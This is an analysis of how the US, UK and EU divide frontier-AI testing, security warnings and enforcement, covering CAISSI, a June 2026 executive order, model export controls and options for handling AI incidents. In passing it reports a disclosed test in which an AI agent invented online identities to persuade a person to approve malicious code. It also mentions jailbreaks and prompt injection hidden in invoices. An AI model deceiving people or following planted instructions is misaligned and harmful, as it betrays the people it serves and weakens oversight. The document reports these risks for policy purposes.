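The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department institute that tests frontier models. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its access to five of the leading developers put it in a strong position to provide guidance and coordination.

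The institute has since become much less useful to anyone outside government. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It had not resumed publishing by November. It has also lacked steady leadership. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in.

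Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the institute in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

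Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the closer relationship could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, but influence inside government doesn't help a bank choose an AI product, and the institute's tests are of little use to the bank unless somebody publishes the results.

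### The June 2026 order

The pause in publication followed an executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order divides the work among several agencies:

- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities.
- **The Treasury** leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle.
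- **CISA** issues directives to federal agencies and helps organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including powerful models where appropriate.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

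Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both from public use until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The department apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), not on any formal test. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider launch.

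The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The think tank is a frequent critic of the president, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. These views are compatible, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its most advanced products will find it hard to refuse a government request, whether or not a court would enforce it.

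Outsiders can't tell how the arrangement works. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit group, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

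Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish the review procedure. A vendor's customers could then at least learn how long a review takes, who gets early access and what could cause a model to be withdrawn. A hospital that depends on a model needs to know the last of these for its emergency plans.

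The order also leaves none of the three agencies with the job of testing products for their buyers, and more openness would not change that. The NSA's process measures how well a model can attack other systems, but a company buying a purchasing agent wants to know how well the agent resists attack. That depends on the whole product, including its harness and permissions. A model that is of no use to a hacker could still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

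More changes may follow. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI's risks and opportunities. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the task force has 120 days to produce its analysis, so it should finish around the start of February.

### How the UK and the EU divide the work

| Job | US | UK | EU |
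|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline advice | CISA and NIST | NCSC | ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and national agencies |
| Technical standards | NIST | The government's code, developed further by ETSI | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Testing models | CAISSI and the NSA | AISI | The Commission's AI Office |
| Warnings | CISA, Gold Eagle and the ISACs | NCSC and sector groups | ENISA and national response teams |
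| Making organisations act | Sector regulators, with large gaps | Sector regulators | National authorities; the AI Office for model developers |

The UK has the simplest division of responsibilities. The NCSC advises, AISI tests, and regulators such as the FCA supervise. They also work together in sector groups such as CMORG. AISI has also studied organisations that adopt AI, by funding the research on shadow AI in Australia. AISI's main weakness is that it has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, so a developer that disliked its findings could make testing harder. The UK also has no body that can make an ordinary firm act, because most offices and shops have no cyber security regulator.

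The EU has more legal power over developers than either the US or the UK. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and fine developers that break the rules. It can do this without a voluntary agreement or export controls. EU-level financial supervisors also suggested this summer how firms could reduce the risks from frontier AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*.

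The drawback of the EU's approach is its complexity. If an attacker uses a hijacked agent to steal patient records, a hospital may have to warn its national cyber authority within 24 hours and the data protection authority within 72. A hospital group with sites in three countries may have to do this three times. The standards needed for the AI Act are also late, so the EU has given itself strong powers before settling many of the technical details.

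### Can developers advise their own customers?

The companies that train frontier models know them best. They can study a new model months before anyone else, and they see how thousands of customers use it. They also make money when organisations adopt AI, so they have a reason to play down the case for waiting. The open letter of 27 August, which several developers signed, urged businesses to use frontier AI tools to strengthen their security, according to Pinsent Masons. The advice is defensible, but it also helps to sell frontier AI.

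The commercial incentive does not always favour reassurance. A serious accident with an agent would cost its developer customers, and developers have published things that make their products look dangerous. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI include a test in which an agent invented online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the US testing institute more money and support. (A respected government tester would make its products easier to sell, so this may not be pure public spirit, but the request is still a good one.)

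A developer's report that its model resisted 95 of 100 attacks is useful evidence for buyers, especially if an outsider can repeat the test, but its opinion that the model is ready for a hospital is closer to sales advice. Developers should therefore supply test results, notice of changes and engineers who can explain both, while someone with no stake in the sale decides what is safe enough.

Organisations need to take similar care with free or cheap help. OpenAI plans to subsidise organisations' access to its cyber security models. That could be very valuable to a small water company, but the company should ask what the service will cost when the subsidy ends and whether it could switch to another supplier.

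### Three possible arrangements

Suppose researchers find a hidden instruction that can hijack an AI purchasing agent used by thousands of organisations. Somebody has to confirm the attack, warn the customers, get the product fixed and check that essential services have installed the fix.

**One lead agency** could do all five jobs. The best argument for this is that everyone would know whom to contact and the legislature could hold one agency responsible. Companies need a clear contact, and some no longer have one at CISA. The best argument against it is that all five jobs would suffer if the agency were weakened. CISA lost about a third of its staff in under two years, and a future government could cut any agency as deeply. A lead agency might also have to punish the firms it advises, in which case they would tell it less.

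**A network with fixed roles** would split the response between several bodies. In the UK, AISI could reproduce the attack, the NCSC could issue the warning and regulators could ask banks and hospitals whether they had installed the fix. Each job would go to the body best suited to it, and the others could carry on if one got into trouble. Mengesha notes that no single actor has authority across all the areas involved. But some tasks could be left without an owner. The NCSC might assume that the vendor was warning small customers while the vendor assumed that the NCSC was, and the furniture shop would hear from nobody. A network therefore needs written roles, regular rehearsals and one body that must do any task not assigned to another.

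**An industry-led system with public backing** would put developers and vendors in charge of the response, with government funding and legal protection for sharing information. It would probably be the fastest option, because vendors can fix their own products and already have every customer's contact details. But a vendor also has a commercial reason to delay warning customers while it quietly prepares a fix. Large companies would also tend to set the agenda, since hospitals and water companies can rarely spare staff to help run such a body. Governments could reduce both problems by paying for small operators' representatives and setting a deadline for warnings, but the more they did this, the more the system would resemble a network with public rules.

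The network looks like the best choice for most countries, mainly because the UK and the EU already have most of the parts it needs. It would be harder to build in the US, where CISA is short of staff and the testing institute has gone quiet. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The US government now has considerable influence over which models developers release, but much less over how organisations secure them afterwards.

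### What happens across borders?

Organisations often adopt models from other countries, so their own governments may have little influence over the suppliers. One example is the export controls in June, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company in Sydney or Manchester could have followed all local guidance and still lost the model its agents ran on. Its government could not have restored access, though it could have advised the company to keep a second model ready.

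US controls also do little about models from elsewhere. The voluntary framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports one lobbyist's view that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. An organisation that runs one of these models on its own computers may have no vendor to warn it about problems, so it needs good baseline advice more than most.

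Under any of the three arrangements, advice is the easiest thing to share between countries because nobody has to follow it. The six cyber agencies agreed on their guidance for agents without a treaty, and each can publish its own edition. Standards also spread fairly easily through ETSI and ISO. The ITU suggests forming a joint group with ISO and its partner body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, to agree on a common list of risks and a framework for testing in sandboxes. This could stop countries from developing incompatible tests for the same agent, although a group that size would probably take years to agree.

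Testing is harder to share because it involves trade secrets and, in the US, classified methods. Government AI institutes formed an international network in 2024, and its members have tried joint tests of agents. Countries could go further and accept one another's results. Around 30 already do this for the security of ordinary IT products, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Its evaluations can take many months, which would be too slow for a model but might suit the parts of an agent that change less often, such as its permission system and logs.

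Warnings need to travel fastest, and a lead agency would have an advantage here because its foreign counterparts would know whom to call. Networks could achieve the same by naming one contact in each country. In finance, the Financial Stability Board brings together central banks and finance ministries, but it can't order them to act. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 countries that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the release and deployment of frontier AI.

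In an industry-led system, by contrast, a vendor can send the same warning to customers in 50 countries within minutes, but it can't compel any of them to install the fix. Only national authorities can do that, and some will act faster than others. A bank that has installed the fix may still be dealing with a foreign supplier whose AI agent is under an attacker's control, so it should keep checking the supplier's invoices against its own records.
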